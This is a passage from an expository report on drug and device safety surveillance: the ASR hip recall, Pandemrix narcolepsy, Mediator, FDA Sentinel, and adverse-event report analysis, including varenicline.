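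The registry's main measure of failure is *revision*, a further operation to replace a failed joint. *Out of joint*, an investigation for the BMJ (Cohen, 2011), quotes the registry's director, Stephen Graves, calling this an "unambiguous end point". A model counts as an outlier if surgeons revise it at least twice as often as others in its class and an independent panel of surgeons agrees with the statistical analysis.

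DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched the ASR (articular surface replacement) hip implant in 2003. Its ball and socket were both cobalt-chrome metal, which in theory would outlast the usual plastic socket. In the resurfacing version, the surgeon put a metal cap on the patient's own thigh bone. The other version, the ASR XL, was a total hip replacement. European rules did not require DePuy to test the resurfacing version in patients before launch, and Australia relied on a European assessment. In some patients, metal debris from the joint destroyed the surrounding muscle and bone.

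In 2006 the registry reported that surgeons were revising ASR resurfacings more often than a rival, the Birmingham hip, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant by September 2007, and the registry informed Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). Surgeons had revised 5.16% of ASR resurfacings within two years (95% confidence interval 3.50% to 7.56%), compared with a normal rate of about 1% a year. A year later the registry also reported the ASR XL. By Graves's count, it warned the TGA and DePuy 17 times between 2007 and 2009.

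*Five-year results of the ASR XL Acetabular System and the ASR Hip* (2011) gives the registry's later figures for the share of hips that surgeons had revised within five years:

| Type of operation | ASR | All other models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hip replacement | 9.3% | 3.4% | 2.7 |
| Resurfacing | 10.9% | 4.0% | 2.7 |

Australian surgeons had implanted 5,573 ASR hips by the end of 2009. If these rates held for all of them, the patients would need about 340 more revisions within five years than they would have with other hips.

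### DePuy's replies

DePuy first told surgeons that they had to position the implant correctly. It then circulated a paper in which one of the surgeons who had designed the ASR argued that the Australian figures did not allow for the time it takes to learn resurfacing. DePuy's marketing staff disputed the registry's definition of a revision. Its sales representatives cited an American study in which 4.9% of patients with the Birmingham hip had adverse events, which are not the same as revisions.

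The point about learning was reasonable, and the registry's data could be used to check it. Surgeons who performed many of these operations had the same failure rates as those who performed few. Surgeons had to learn to use the other resurfacing hips too, and the ASR XL did badly even though total hip replacement was not a new technique. In England, Tony Nargol, an experienced resurfacing surgeon, was also seeing failures, and DePuy staff proposed in an e-mail to blame his technique. His colleague David Langton traced the wear to the ASR's shallow cup, whose edge rubbed against the ball. Nobody could have found this cause from the registry's figures, which could show only that the hip was failing.

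The TGA accepted DePuy's proposal to train surgeons. According to an Australian Senate inquiry, the agency's expert group did not review the registry's 2007 data until May and June 2008, and did not meet again for almost 18 months. In December 2009, with about 30 implants waiting for review, the group agreed that the ASR should no longer be sold. DePuy withdrew it from Australia that month.

Surgeons had reacted sooner. *Additional Comments by Independent Senator Nick Xenophon* quotes Graves as saying that use of the resurfacing version fell most in 2007, before the company's training began.

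The head of the TGA, Rohan Hammett, defended its caution. By 2011 the registry had identified 76 devices with high revision rates. Experts had considered all of them, and only 15 had then left the market. Hammett said many of the devices were useful and withdrawing them automatically would not help patients. That is a fair reason to investigate before acting, but it doesn't explain why the experts stopped meeting.

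Surgeons in other countries kept implanting the ASR until DePuy recalled it worldwide on August 24, 2010. About 93,000 people had received one. DePuy attributed the recall to new data from the registry for England and Wales, which showed five-year revision rates of 12% for resurfacing and 13% for the ASR XL. Graves told the inquiry that the Australian registry had been reporting the problem for years, and that a second registry had added "a lot more strength" to the idea.

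Publicity may have raised the English figures, which increased rapidly soon after the British regulator issued an alert about metal-on-metal hips, but the Australian warning of 2007 came well before that alert. Revision is a slightly more ambiguous measure than Graves suggested, because it happens only if a surgeon decides to operate. It also misses patients who are in pain but have not had another operation.

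Senators asked Johnson & Johnson when it had first learned of the high revision rates. The company mentioned the 2006 Australian report, which had found no significant difference, and then the English figures from 2010. The committee thought it highly unlikely that the company had been unaware of the problem before 2010, since the TGA had discussed it with the company in September 2007. A year after the recall, DePuy (2011) welcomed English registry results in a press release, saying they confirmed the "continued clinical success" of its other hips and knees.

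The company also had to report each early revision to the TGA. The agency had received 69 such reports by December 2009 and another 332 by the spring of 2011. The 69 reports would have been hard to interpret without the registry's count of operations.

### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

Pandemrix was GSK's vaccine against the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Finland gave it to three quarters of its children and teenagers, almost all in the last nine weeks of that year. A few months later, doctors began to see unusually many children with narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that causes extreme daytime sleepiness. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy following the 2009 H1N1* describes a 17-fold increase among under-17s in 2010. Of 54 newly diagnosed children, 50 had received Pandemrix within the eight months before their symptoms began. About 40 would probably have had the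 vaccine even if it was harmless, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

*AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence* (Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues, 2012) is a cohort study of all 915,854 people in Finland born from 1991 to 2005. The researchers used personal identity numbers to link vaccination dates from the electronic records of local health centers to diagnoses from hospital registers. When they checked 1,000 randomly chosen people against the original vaccination records, they found only four errors. Narcolepsy specialists then reviewed the medical records of all 71 children with a new diagnosis and confirmed 67.

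Each child contributed unvaccinated time until the day of the vaccination and vaccinated time afterwards. The main results cover January 2009 to mid-August 2010:

| Status | Years of follow-up | Cases | Cases per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated | 986,195 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Vaccinated | 510,874 | 46 | 9.0 |

The rate of narcolepsy was 12.7 times as high in vaccinated children as in unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 30.8). Narcolepsy developed in 46 vaccinated children, compared with about four expected at the unvaccinated rate. Nohynek and colleagues estimated that the vaccine led to one case for every 16,000 children who received it.

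Six of the seven unvaccinated cases dated from before the vaccination campaign, so the comparison is partly between two periods. Something other than the vaccine might have changed in late 2009, most obviously the influenza itself. In China, narcolepsy increased about threefold after the pandemic, apparently without any connection to vaccination. But if something had raised every Finnish child's risk to the level of the vaccinated, there should have been about 21 cases among unvaccinated children after the campaign began, and there was only one. Blood tests on Finnish patients did not point to H1N1 infection either, according to *No Serological Evidence of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Virus Infection as a Contributing*.

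### The effect of publicity

On August 16, 2010, Sweden's medicines agency announced that it had seen cases of narcolepsy after Pandemrix, and the Finnish media picked up the story. After that, the average time between referral to a specialist and diagnosis for Finnish children fell from 122 days to 42. Such publicity can distort a study even when the records are complete, because parents of a sleepy child are more likely to see a doctor if they know the child had the vaccine. They may also misdate the first symptoms, as parents could with the MMR vaccine.

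Nohynek and colleagues therefore ended their main analysis on August 15. They dated each case from the first time a school nurse or doctor recorded the child's sleepiness, which is less open to distortion than a parent's memory or the date of diagnosis. They also tried ending the analysis on February 22, 2010, when a member of the team first suggested that an H1N1 infection might have triggered one of the cases. The increase was still significant, except when they counted cases from the date of diagnosis, because few of the children had been diagnosed by then.

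Extending the analysis to December 2010 lowered the relative risk slightly, to 11.4. If publicity had produced the result, including the months of heaviest publicity should have raised the relative risk.

A Swedish cohort study, which also covered the whole population, found an almost sevenfold increase in narcolepsy with cataplexy (sudden muscle weakness). Seven is within the confidence interval of the Finnish estimate, and the rate among unvaccinated children was nearly the same in both countries. Canada and the United Kingdom had not seen an increase when the Finnish study came out, but *Antigenic Differences between AS03 Adjuvanted Influenza A (H1N1) Pandemic Vaccines* lists later findings of an association in the UK, Norway, Ireland and France. *From discovery to licensure, the Adjuvant System story* maintained that clear evidence of causality was still lacking. The biological mechanism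 was uncertain, but it is hard to think of an explanation other than the vaccine for such a large increase in so many countries.

### Mediator

The French company Servier sold benfluorex as Mediator from 1976, mainly for overweight people with diabetes. The drug is chemically related to fenfluramine, the half of fen-phen that left the market in 1997. A decade later, about 300,000 people a year in France were still taking Mediator. Doctors elsewhere had published two reports of heart valve disease in Mediator patients, in 2003 and 2006, before Irène Frachon began to suspect the drug.

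*Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* (Frachon, Etienne and colleagues, 2010) identified 682 patients with a leaking mitral valve at the researchers' hospital in Brest. The files of 27 patients showed no cause. The researchers compared these cases with 54 similar patients whose leak had a known cause. Nurses who did not know which group a patient was in telephoned the patients and their doctors to ask about medicines. Nineteen of the 27 cases had taken Mediator, compared with three of the 54 controls, and all three controls had started it after their diagnosis. The odds ratio was 17.1 after adjustment for weight, diabetes and use of a related diet drug, though with so few patients the confidence interval ran from 3.5 to 83.

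France's national health insurance fund could study far more people through its payment records. Its researchers compared 43,044 people with diabetes who had taken Mediator with 1,005,129 who had not. *Benfluorex, valvulopathies cardiaques et décès* (Weill, Païta and colleagues, 2010) reports that users were about four times as likely to need a heart valve replaced. French authorities suspended sales in November 2009.

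A *Letter to the Editor* criticized the fund's study because its records did not include smoking or body mass index. Weight was a reasonable concern with a drug for overweight people, but Frachon and colleagues had adjusted for it and still found a strong association. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* (Derumeaux, Ernande and colleagues, 2012) also reported valve damage in a randomized trial, which largely avoids this problem. The trial team included staff of Servier's research institute.

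The number of deaths was harder to establish. In August 2010, the politician Gérard Bapt cited an estimate of 500 to 1,000 in Le Monde. The next day, the medicines agency asked the fund to investigate, and the fund reported back in less than five weeks. It had identified 303,259 people who took Mediator in 2006. By the end of 2009, hospitals had admitted 556 of them for leaking heart valves, and 58 of those patients had died by July 2010.

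The fund had no comparison group for this analysis, and several of the 58 people had died of cancer, so Mediator may not have caused all of the deaths. But the fund also could not follow patients from the drug's first three decades, because it no longer held individual prescription records from before 2006. HealthDay's *Fen-Phen Derivative Likely Caused >1,000 Deaths in France* reports a later estimate, based partly on sales figures, of about 1,300 deaths and 3,100 hospital admissions in total from 1976 to 2009. This estimate is approximate because it applies results from recent patients to people who took the drug decades earlier.

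### From first signal to action

| Product | First signal | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR hip | Significant excess in the Australian registry, September 2007 | Withdrawal in Australia, December 2009 | 27 months |
| | | Worldwide recall, August 2010 | 35 months |
| Pandemrix | Reports of narcolepsy, early 2010 | Finland stops using the vaccine, August 2010 | About 6 months |
| Mediator | Published case report, 2003 | Suspension in France, November 2009 | More than 6 years |

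Finland acted fastest, but it had already vaccinated nearly all the children who were going to get Pandemrix. It acted on reported cases, before the register-based cohort study existed. That study later showed how large the risk was.

Evidence about the ASR hip came early, and the company and the regulators caused most of the delay. The delay over Mediator came mostly before anyone had searched the insurance records. The fund's study of deaths took five weeks, which suggests it could have produced evidence quickly if someone had asked sooner.

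The Australian joint registry's routine comparisons would be harder to make for medicines, because the registry tracks one main outcome for a limited range of products. Checking 1,000 drugs against 100 diagnoses would mean 100,000 comparisons, and about 2,500 harmless pairs would look significantly harmful by chance alone. If a doctor already suspects that a drug causes a disease, researchers need to test only that pair.

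### Access in 2025 and 2026

Since the ASR affair, Australia's regulator has had online access to the joint registry's data, which is about six weeks old. Researchers still use the registry to compare individual models. For example, *Seventeen-year outcomes for a contemporary total hip resurfacing prosthesis in Australia* covers operations up to the end of 2023.

Elsewhere, access is often slow or limited to insiders. Only authorized staff at the French fund could carry out the Mediator studies, and they could not use dates of death until a separate ministerial order allowed it in 2007. Worldwide, less than 3% of health data goes to secondary uses such as research and regulation, according to Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation*.

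The European Health Data Space is meant to change this. Researchers and regulators will apply to a national body for access to health records, and where possible they will query the data where it is held instead of receiving a copy (heise online, *European Health Data Space enters into force*). The EU regulation took effect on March 26, 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from March 2029. Genomic data will follow by 2031, and countries outside the EU will be able to join by 2034.

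The system was still being built in 2026. That April, the European Commission set out how the system's oversight board will operate, according to Taylor Wessing's *EHDS implementation*, and the Commission has until March 2027 to adopt several of the detailed rules. People will be able to opt out of secondary use, so the records may be less complete than those Finland used.

Combining data from several countries would help with rare harms. Finland, with only 5.3 million people, could measure the risk from Pandemrix because the increase was so large. If the vaccine had only doubled the risk of narcolepsy, the study would have found about seven cases among vaccinated children instead of the four expected without the vaccine. Chance alone would produce seven or more cases about 7% of the time.

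Covering more people would not add information that nobody recorded. Insurance records often omit smoking, weight and any product that people obtain without a prescription or an operation. Doctors don't prescribe chatbots, for instance, so Danish researchers studying chatbot use had to search the text of psychiatric patients' notes.

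## FDA Sentinel: a standing system for questioning health-insurance records

French officials asked for figures on Mediator deaths only after the drug had left the market. The US Congress wanted the FDA to be able to get such figures from health records at any time. According to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 after the outcry over Vioxx. The Act required a system that could identify the risks of drugs already on sale, using data on at least 100 million people. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008 and announced in 2016 that it was fully operational.

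### Sending the question to the data

The insurers and health systems in Sentinel, known as *data partners*, keep their own medical records instead of sending them to a central database, and the FDA has no direct access to them. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* describes how the agency uses these records. Each partner first converts its data into the Sentinel Common Data Model, a standard set of tables for prescriptions, diagnoses, hospital visits and so on. FDA staff then design a study with the Sentinel Operations Center, which runs the network under contract. The center writes a program and sends it to the partners, who run it on their own computers and return summary results without patients' names. The center combines these results into a report for the FDA.

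Combining the results matters most for rare harms. Suppose four insurers each have 100,000 users of a new drug and 100,000 users of a similar older one. Each finds six cases of a disease among users of the new drug and three among users of the old one. If the drugs were equally safe, a single insurer would see a split at least that bad for the new drug about one time in four. A split at least as bad as the combined total, 24 cases against 12, would occur only about one time in 30. The insurers can combine these counts without telling anyone else who the patients are.

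One of the standard tables records when each person was enrolled with the insurer. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* explains that claims data are a complete record of prescriptions dispensed outside hospital, medical visits and hospital stays during those periods. If an enrolled patient has no claim for a heart attack, researchers can be fairly confident that no hospital treated her for one. They can't infer this for the time after she changes insurer.

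The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) reports that 128.7 million people were enrolled and adding new data as of April 2024, about 20 times the membership of the Kaiser plan in Graham's Vioxx study. The number of people who have ever been in the database is less certain. The assessment gives 371 million patient identifiers since 2000, whereas Desai's *Advances in Drug Safety Surveillance Infrastructure in the US FDA Sentinel* (2025) gives 500.1 million and warns that people who changed insurers may appear twice. The larger figure is probably more than the number of people who have lived in the United States since 2000, so many people must be counted twice.

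### From one infant to a label change

A recent query began when FDA staff, during routine monitoring, found a published report of an infant who developed severe hypoglycemia (low blood sugar) while taking nadolol for a hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. Nadolol is a beta-blocker, a class of drugs used mainly for heart disease and high blood pressure. Doctors also give beta-blockers to children for unapproved purposes, and the FDA did not know how many children were taking them.

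The FDA used Sentinel to find out which children took beta-blockers and for what conditions, and to measure how often they developed hypoglycemia. The case report couldn't provide that rate because it lacked the number of children taking the drugs. The agency considered the Sentinel results alongside spontaneous reports, published cases and poison center records. It then approved a label warning for all beta-blockers about hypoglycemia in children and in other patients who can't describe their symptoms. Because the FDA based its decision on all the evidence, it is hard to say whether it would have acted without Sentinel.

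Another safety question took much longer to settle, though Sentinel's findings were reassuring. Modafinil and armodafinil are drugs for excessive sleepiness. In 2019, an interim report from a registry of women who had taken them while pregnant suggested that their babies had more heart malformations than usual. The registry was small, and confounding was possible. In two analyses over the next year, Sentinel researchers found no association between the drugs and heart malformations. The FDA then asked about other malformations, and a 2022 analysis found no association with those either. In September 2025, the agency was still reviewing that result.

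According to the Sentinel Initiative, its standard programs often allow a safety analysis in months instead of several years. That is an improvement on Graham's Vioxx study, which took nearly three years, but a decision can still be slow after a quick analysis, as the modafinil case shows.

### When the records are not enough

Sentinel also affects who studies a drug. The FDA can require a company to do a safety study after approval only if it determines that spontaneous reports and Sentinel would not be sufficient. If Sentinel is sufficient, the agency plans to do the study itself. For example, it studied serious infections in Crohn's disease patients taking ustekinumab, a Johnson & Johnson drug that suppresses the immune system, and concluded that the existing label was adequate. If Sentinel is not sufficient, the FDA can order the manufacturer to do the study, and the evidence again comes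 from the company.

According to a presentation from the Sentinel System (2024), the FDA judged the system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021, including 165 of the 187 that arose before a drug's approval. These numbers probably make Sentinel look worse than it is, because the FDA generally records its reasons only when it is about to order a company to run a study, and it issues most of those orders when it approves a drug.

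The assessment lists what was missing from 2022 to 2024. A concern can appear in more than one row, and the figures exclude concerns mainly about harm to a pregnancy or newborn.

| What Sentinel lacked | Number of safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results, vital signs and similar clinical data | 60 |
| Diagnosis codes that could identify the condition adequately | 43 |
| A validated method of finding the condition from codes | 25 |
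| Information found only in clinical notes and similar text | 25 |
| Long enough follow-up | 25 |
| A link to another source, such as causes of death | 21 |
| Data on over-the-counter medicines | 9 |
| Enough patients | 3 |

Only three concerns needed a larger database. Insurers record what they need to pay a bill. A claim shows that a patient had a blood test but usually not the result, and there is no claim for aspirin bought at a supermarket. Too short a follow-up was mostly a problem for cancers, which can take many years to appear.

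Sometimes the FDA wanted more certainty than the codes could give. Eight of the concerns involved progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection. Researchers already had a method for finding the infection in claims data, and about 90% of the patients identified this way had it. The FDA still wanted either a review of medical charts or a method developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, who would be taking the drugs. This seems reasonable, since multiple sclerosis also damages the brain and could be mistaken for the infection.

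Sentinel has begun to close some of these gaps. In 2024, it linked its Medicare and Medicaid records to the National Death Index, which gives causes of death. It has also built a separate network that combines claims with electronic health records, including some doctors' notes. This network covers more than 25 million people, a fifth as many as the main database, so it is less suitable for studying rare harms.

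### Label changes and reassurance

The FDA ran 86 studies through Sentinel between 2022 and 2024. According to the assessment, they contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal. In 17 studies, the agency concluded that it did not need to act.

The pattern was similar over a longer period. From 2016 to 2024, the FDA disclosed 119 drug studies, of which 87 were complete. Their most common results were:

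| Result | Completed studies | Share of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance that no further action was needed | 27 | 31% |
| Contribution to a label change | 10 | 11% |
| Support for monitoring new safety signals | 7 | 8% |

At a December 2025 meeting with drug companies, the FDA reported 12 label changes from 784 analyses since 2016, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). Dividing one number by the other would be misleading, because a single study often includes several analyses and many analyses only describe how people use a drug.

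A reassuring result is useful if the study could have found a harm of the size that people feared. With claims data this isn't always clear, since missing diagnoses or confounding can hide a real effect. Outsiders can check much of the work because Sentinel publishes its results and the code for its statistical comparisons, and researchers can run the same programs on their own data if they convert them to the common format. But the FDA has withheld the details of another 23 studies. The Sentinel Operations Center also prepared the assessment of its own system, so it had an interest in showing that the work was useful, though four label changes in three years is a modest claim.

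The FDA has also used Sentinel to relax safety rules. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, so a safety program required regular blood tests and documentation of the results. Sentinel researchers examined how many patients were getting the tests and how many developed the condition. In November 2024, after seeing this and other evidence, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary for safe use. The agency ended the program the following June.

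### Searching for harms that nobody suspects

In all these cases, someone already suspected a particular harm. Congress also wanted Sentinel to find unexpected harms, and in 2022 the FDA tried this on three drugs using free software called TreeScan.

TreeScan arranges diagnoses in a tree, from broad groups such as heart disease down to individual codes. For each branch, it compares the number of cases after people start a drug with the number expected. The expected number can come from users of a similar drug or from the same patients at another time. Because TreeScan tests broad and narrow groups together, it can find an excess that is spread thinly across several related codes.

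To limit false alarms from so many comparisons, TreeScan repeatedly simulates data in which the drug has no effect and records the largest excess anywhere in the tree each time. It raises an alert only if an excess in the real data is larger than nearly all of these simulated ones. With the usual 5% threshold, about one harmless drug in 20 would trigger an alert by chance, however many diagnoses the tree contains.

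This procedure does not remove confounding. For semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, TreeScan raised alerts for nausea and diarrhea, which were known side effects, but also for obesity and sleep apnea, which are common among people who take the drug. For erenumab, a migraine drug, the alerts included headaches and a type of disease of the brain's blood vessels. Reviewers looked at the histories of individual patients with the blood-vessel disease and thought the drug was probably not the cause.

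The FDA made these searches routine and had run them on eight products by December 2025. It investigated two of the resulting alerts as possible new safety signals, but closed both before a full evaluation, so the searches have not yet led to a confirmed harm that nobody had already suspected. Sentinel's results so far come almost entirely from testing suspicions that arose elsewhere.

Eight products is a small number. Most of them were popular new drugs, and the trials had probably already found their common side effects. The three pilot searches also left out cancer and outcomes related to pregnancy, so they could not have found a harm like the one DES caused.

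### User fees and the plan for a central database

Sentinel's total cost is hard to establish. The FDA planned contracts worth up to $220 million for three new centers, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Sentinel To Begin Expansion This Fall*, and set the centers up in 2019. In March 2026 it awarded Harvard Pilgrim Health Care a temporary contract worth up to $31.7 million over 18 months, without competition, according to HigherGov's *Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026). The full amount would come to about $21 million a year, or 16 cents for each person whose data is currently being added.

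Drug companies pay for part of Sentinel through user fees, which mainly fund the FDA's reviews of new drugs. Every five years the agency negotiates with the industry over what the fees should support, and Congress then has to renew the law. The companies can't see or alter the insurers' records, but they have some influence over Sentinel's budget. One of the industry's negotiators in 2025 came from Johnson & Johnson. At the end of 2024, Sentinel had unfinished studies of three of the company's drugs. The minutes of the talks contain no sign of pressure over any particular study.

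The FDA asked only for enough money to maintain Sentinel, according to its minutes of talks in early November 2025. A month later, it proposed to keep annual operating funding the same and to use some of it for ten staff. It did not ask to renew $14 million for projects on drug safety in pregnancy or $2.25 million for work on statistical methods, because both were due to finish.

Industry representatives said they valued Sentinel, but they asked for more explanation of the sufficiency decisions and more access to the data. Companies can already use part of the network through a program at the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA. According to the FDA minutes of December 10, the representatives also asked about Sentinel's annual spending and the source of the money. They believed that fees were supposed to supplement government funding, not replace it. The FDA replied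 that parts of their counterproposal were not feasible, and the two sides were still negotiating on January 7 (FDA, 2026).

The FDA published a proposed agreement for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 on August 14, 2026, and took public comments until mid-October. The agency can't collect the fees after September 2027 unless Congress passes a new law, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

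The FDA plans to abandon the distributed design. According to FDA minutes, the agency told the industry in November 2025 that under Sentinel 3.0, all the data would be on one platform and FDA staff would analyze them directly. The agency also expects to get more laboratory results and doctors' notes, which would address the most common reason Sentinel has been judged insufficient. But insurers would no longer keep patients' records behind their own firewalls, an arrangement the FDA has credited with protecting privacy, and some may be less willing to take part.

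In March 2026 the FDA was still asking companies how they might supply the data. It was considering a single broker that would buy or license records from many sources, remove patients' identities and provide access through the government's platform, according to HigherGov's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026). Harvard Pilgrim's temporary contract can keep the existing network running until September 2027, when the current user-fee law expires.

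## Complaint databases, outside analysts and reporters

Few outsiders can search the insurance records behind Sentinel, but anyone can read for free most of the complaints the US government receives about drugs, medical devices and vehicles. Complaints are weaker evidence than insurance records because they don't show how many people used the product, and the agencies that collect them rarely establish whether it caused the harm. Still, a few persistent analysts and reporters have used them, along with documents that agencies had not published, to challenge manufacturers and sometimes the agencies.

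### Who files the complaints

The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) contains spontaneous reports about drugs, most of which arrive through the manufacturers. The equivalent for medical devices is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report to it, while doctors and patients may choose to, according to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). A typical report names the device and its maker and briefly describes what happened, often with the manufacturer's comments. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* cautions that MAUDE has no count of procedures, so it can't show which of two devices is riskier.

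Companies write most of the reports in FAERS and MAUDE, so neither is strictly independent. NHTSA's vehicle complaints are more independent because drivers send them directly to the agency. NHTSA also publishes these complaints, unlike much of the carmakers' early-warning data, so the Wisconsin State Patrol could find those about Cobalt ignition switches.

In March 2026 the FDA began merging seven databases, which it said handled about 6 million reports a year, into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It now publishes drug reports in real time instead of every quarter. Device reports were due to move to AEMS by the end of May. That would help researchers, because *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) explains that a search of MAUDE, the device database, covered only the previous ten years and returned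 at most 500 records. It is unclear whether the FDA met the deadline. In early June Chen (2026), who writes for device companies, described the move as complete, but in mid-July The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still treated MAUDE as a working database, so the FDA may have been running both.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts who have only reports can't calculate how often a drug causes harm, but they can compare reports with other reports. The *proportional reporting ratio* is the share of a drug's reports that name a particular event, divided by the share for all other drugs. In this invented example, the event is liver failure:

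| Reports about | All reports | Reports of liver failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| All other drugs | 400,000 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6. If liver failure were as common in this drug's reports as in those for other drugs, only about five would mention it. A common rule of thumb is that a ratio of 2 or more counts as a signal if there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation.

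The ratio doesn't change when publicity increases all reports about a drug equally. If a drug becomes so well known that people report every kind of problem with it twice as often, it will have 60 reports of liver failure among 2,000, and the ratio will still be 6.

Publicity about one particular harm distorts the ratio. Suppose a television program about liver failure prompts 40 more people to report it. The drug now has 70 reports of liver failure out of 1,040, and the ratio jumps to about 13, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. Lawsuits have the same effect when law firms look for clients with a specific injury. Lawsuits can also hide a signal. If 2,000 people report blood clots because of a lawsuit, the 30 cases of liver failure become 1% of the drug's reports, and the ratio falls to 2.

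The ratio is also not a relative risk. If the drug had caused less nausea and so had only 500 reports in total, the ratio for liver failure would be 12, even though the number of liver failures would be the same.

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) gives some idea of how much publicity affects reporting. QuarterWatch's *New Signals for Liraglutide, Quetiapine and Varenicline* (2011) compared serious reports about the drug in the third quarters of 2009 and 2010, a period of alarming studies, news coverage and legal claims. Reports rose from 1,941 to 3,068 while prescriptions fell from 585,000 to 315,000, so the number of reports per prescription almost tripled. QuarterWatch attributed the increase to public awareness and lawsuits. It excluded reports openly submitted by lawyers (4,468 across all drugs in the third quarter of 2010), but it could not identify every report prompted by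 a lawsuit.

### Thomas Moore and varenicline

The nonprofit Institute for Safe Medication Practices published QuarterWatch. Thomas Moore directed QuarterWatch part-time and largely as a volunteer. Each quarter he downloaded the FDA's reports, stored them in his own database, and compared them with a commercial supplier's prescription estimates.

In May 2008 he drew attention to varenicline (Chantix), a Pfizer drug that helps people stop smoking. In the last quarter of 2007 it had accounted for more reports of serious harm than any other drug in the United States, and many of those reports involved psychiatric problems. Pfizer replied that the number was not out of line for a drug that more than 5.5 million Americans had taken, according to Medical Economics' *Chantix under fire*. Around the same time, the federal agency that oversees trucking advised medical examiners not to approve commercial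 drivers who were taking the drug.

In Vivo Blog (2008) doubted that varenicline belonged at the top of the list, because its psychiatric effects had been discussed so much. The timing supports this doubt. According to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, the proportional reporting ratio for suicidal behavior first reached the threshold for a signal in the last quarter of 2007, and the FDA issued its first advisory that November. Reporting also rose after another warning in February 2008, according to an October bulletin from the Department of Veterans Affairs' pharmacy service (National PBM, 2008). By the time Moore published, the drug's effects were hard to separate from those of the warnings. In July 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

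Moore made his best find a year later, when varenicline again had more serious reports than any other drug he regularly monitored. Company reports carry a date, and he noticed that 589 of the new ones concerned events from earlier years, some as far back as 2006. These included 150 suicides. The database had previously contained 122, with 37 reported through Pfizer and 85 directly by health professionals and the public. More than half of the known suicides had therefore been missing from the database while the FDA was deciding on its warning.

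The FDA told QuarterWatch that Pfizer had listed these cases in quarterly text documents without also entering them in the database. Other companies had done the same, and the agency had not fully realized it until 2010. Moore asked why anyone would file a suicide among routine, expected events. Pfizer declined to answer, saying a QuarterWatch team member might be involved in lawsuits over the drug. Moore disclosed that he had agreed in February 2011 to be a consulting expert in the varenicline litigation. The FDA said the missing reports only confirmed what it knew and would not have changed its position, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Check Up* (2011).

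The 272 reported suicides have to be compared with the number expected among people taking varenicline. The American suicide rate was about 12 per 100,000 people a year. If 5.5 million people each took the drug for the usual 12 weeks, about 150 of them would have killed themselves in that time even if it was harmless, and smokers have a higher suicide rate than other people. But nobody knows what share of such suicides is reported to the FDA, so the true number could have been far above 272.

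Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2011), in *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments*, tried to get around this by comparing varenicline with nicotine patches, gum and similar products, whose users are also trying to quit smoking. Depression or suicidal behavior appeared in 2,925 of 9,575 serious reports about varenicline (31%) and 95 of 1,917 about nicotine products (5%). The proportional reporting ratio is about 6, but they preferred the odds ratio, which is 8.4.

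They also checked reports of headache and pain, and found no significant difference between the smoking treatments. This suggests that people were not simply reporting everything more often for varenicline. But it does little to rule out an effect of publicity, because news stories about suicide would prompt people to report suicidal thoughts, not headaches. Moore and colleagues mentioned a British study of medical records that had found no link, but set it aside partly because they thought the records captured psychiatric events poorly.

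A later randomized trial was much more reassuring. The FDA had required the study, and Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which made two of the drugs tested, paid for it, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Study provides reassuring data on neuropsychiatric side effects of smoking cessation drugs*. In *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers*, Anthenelli, Benowitz and West (2016) assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Among those with no psychiatric history, 1.3% had moderate or severe psychiatric events on varenicline and 2.4% on the placebo. Among those with such a history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

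If varenicline had multiplied the risk of depression as the reports seemed to suggest, the trial should have shown it. The trial was less informative about suicide, because only about 2,000 participants took varenicline and anyone at risk of suicide was excluded, as The Hospitalist noted. A drug that caused one suicide per 10,000 users would probably have caused none in the trial, but it would have caused about 550 among 5.5 million people.

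Davies and Thomas argued in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline* (2016) that the boxed warning led patients and doctors to believe in a causal effect that the evidence didn't support. The FDA removed the warning in December 2016. Moore was right that hundreds of reports were missing, but he was probably wrong to call the drug unsafe for widespread use. Such a mistake matters because smoking is so dangerous, and in the trial the odds of quitting were 3.6 times as high on varenicline as on the placebo.

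### Suing for Tesla's Autosteer data
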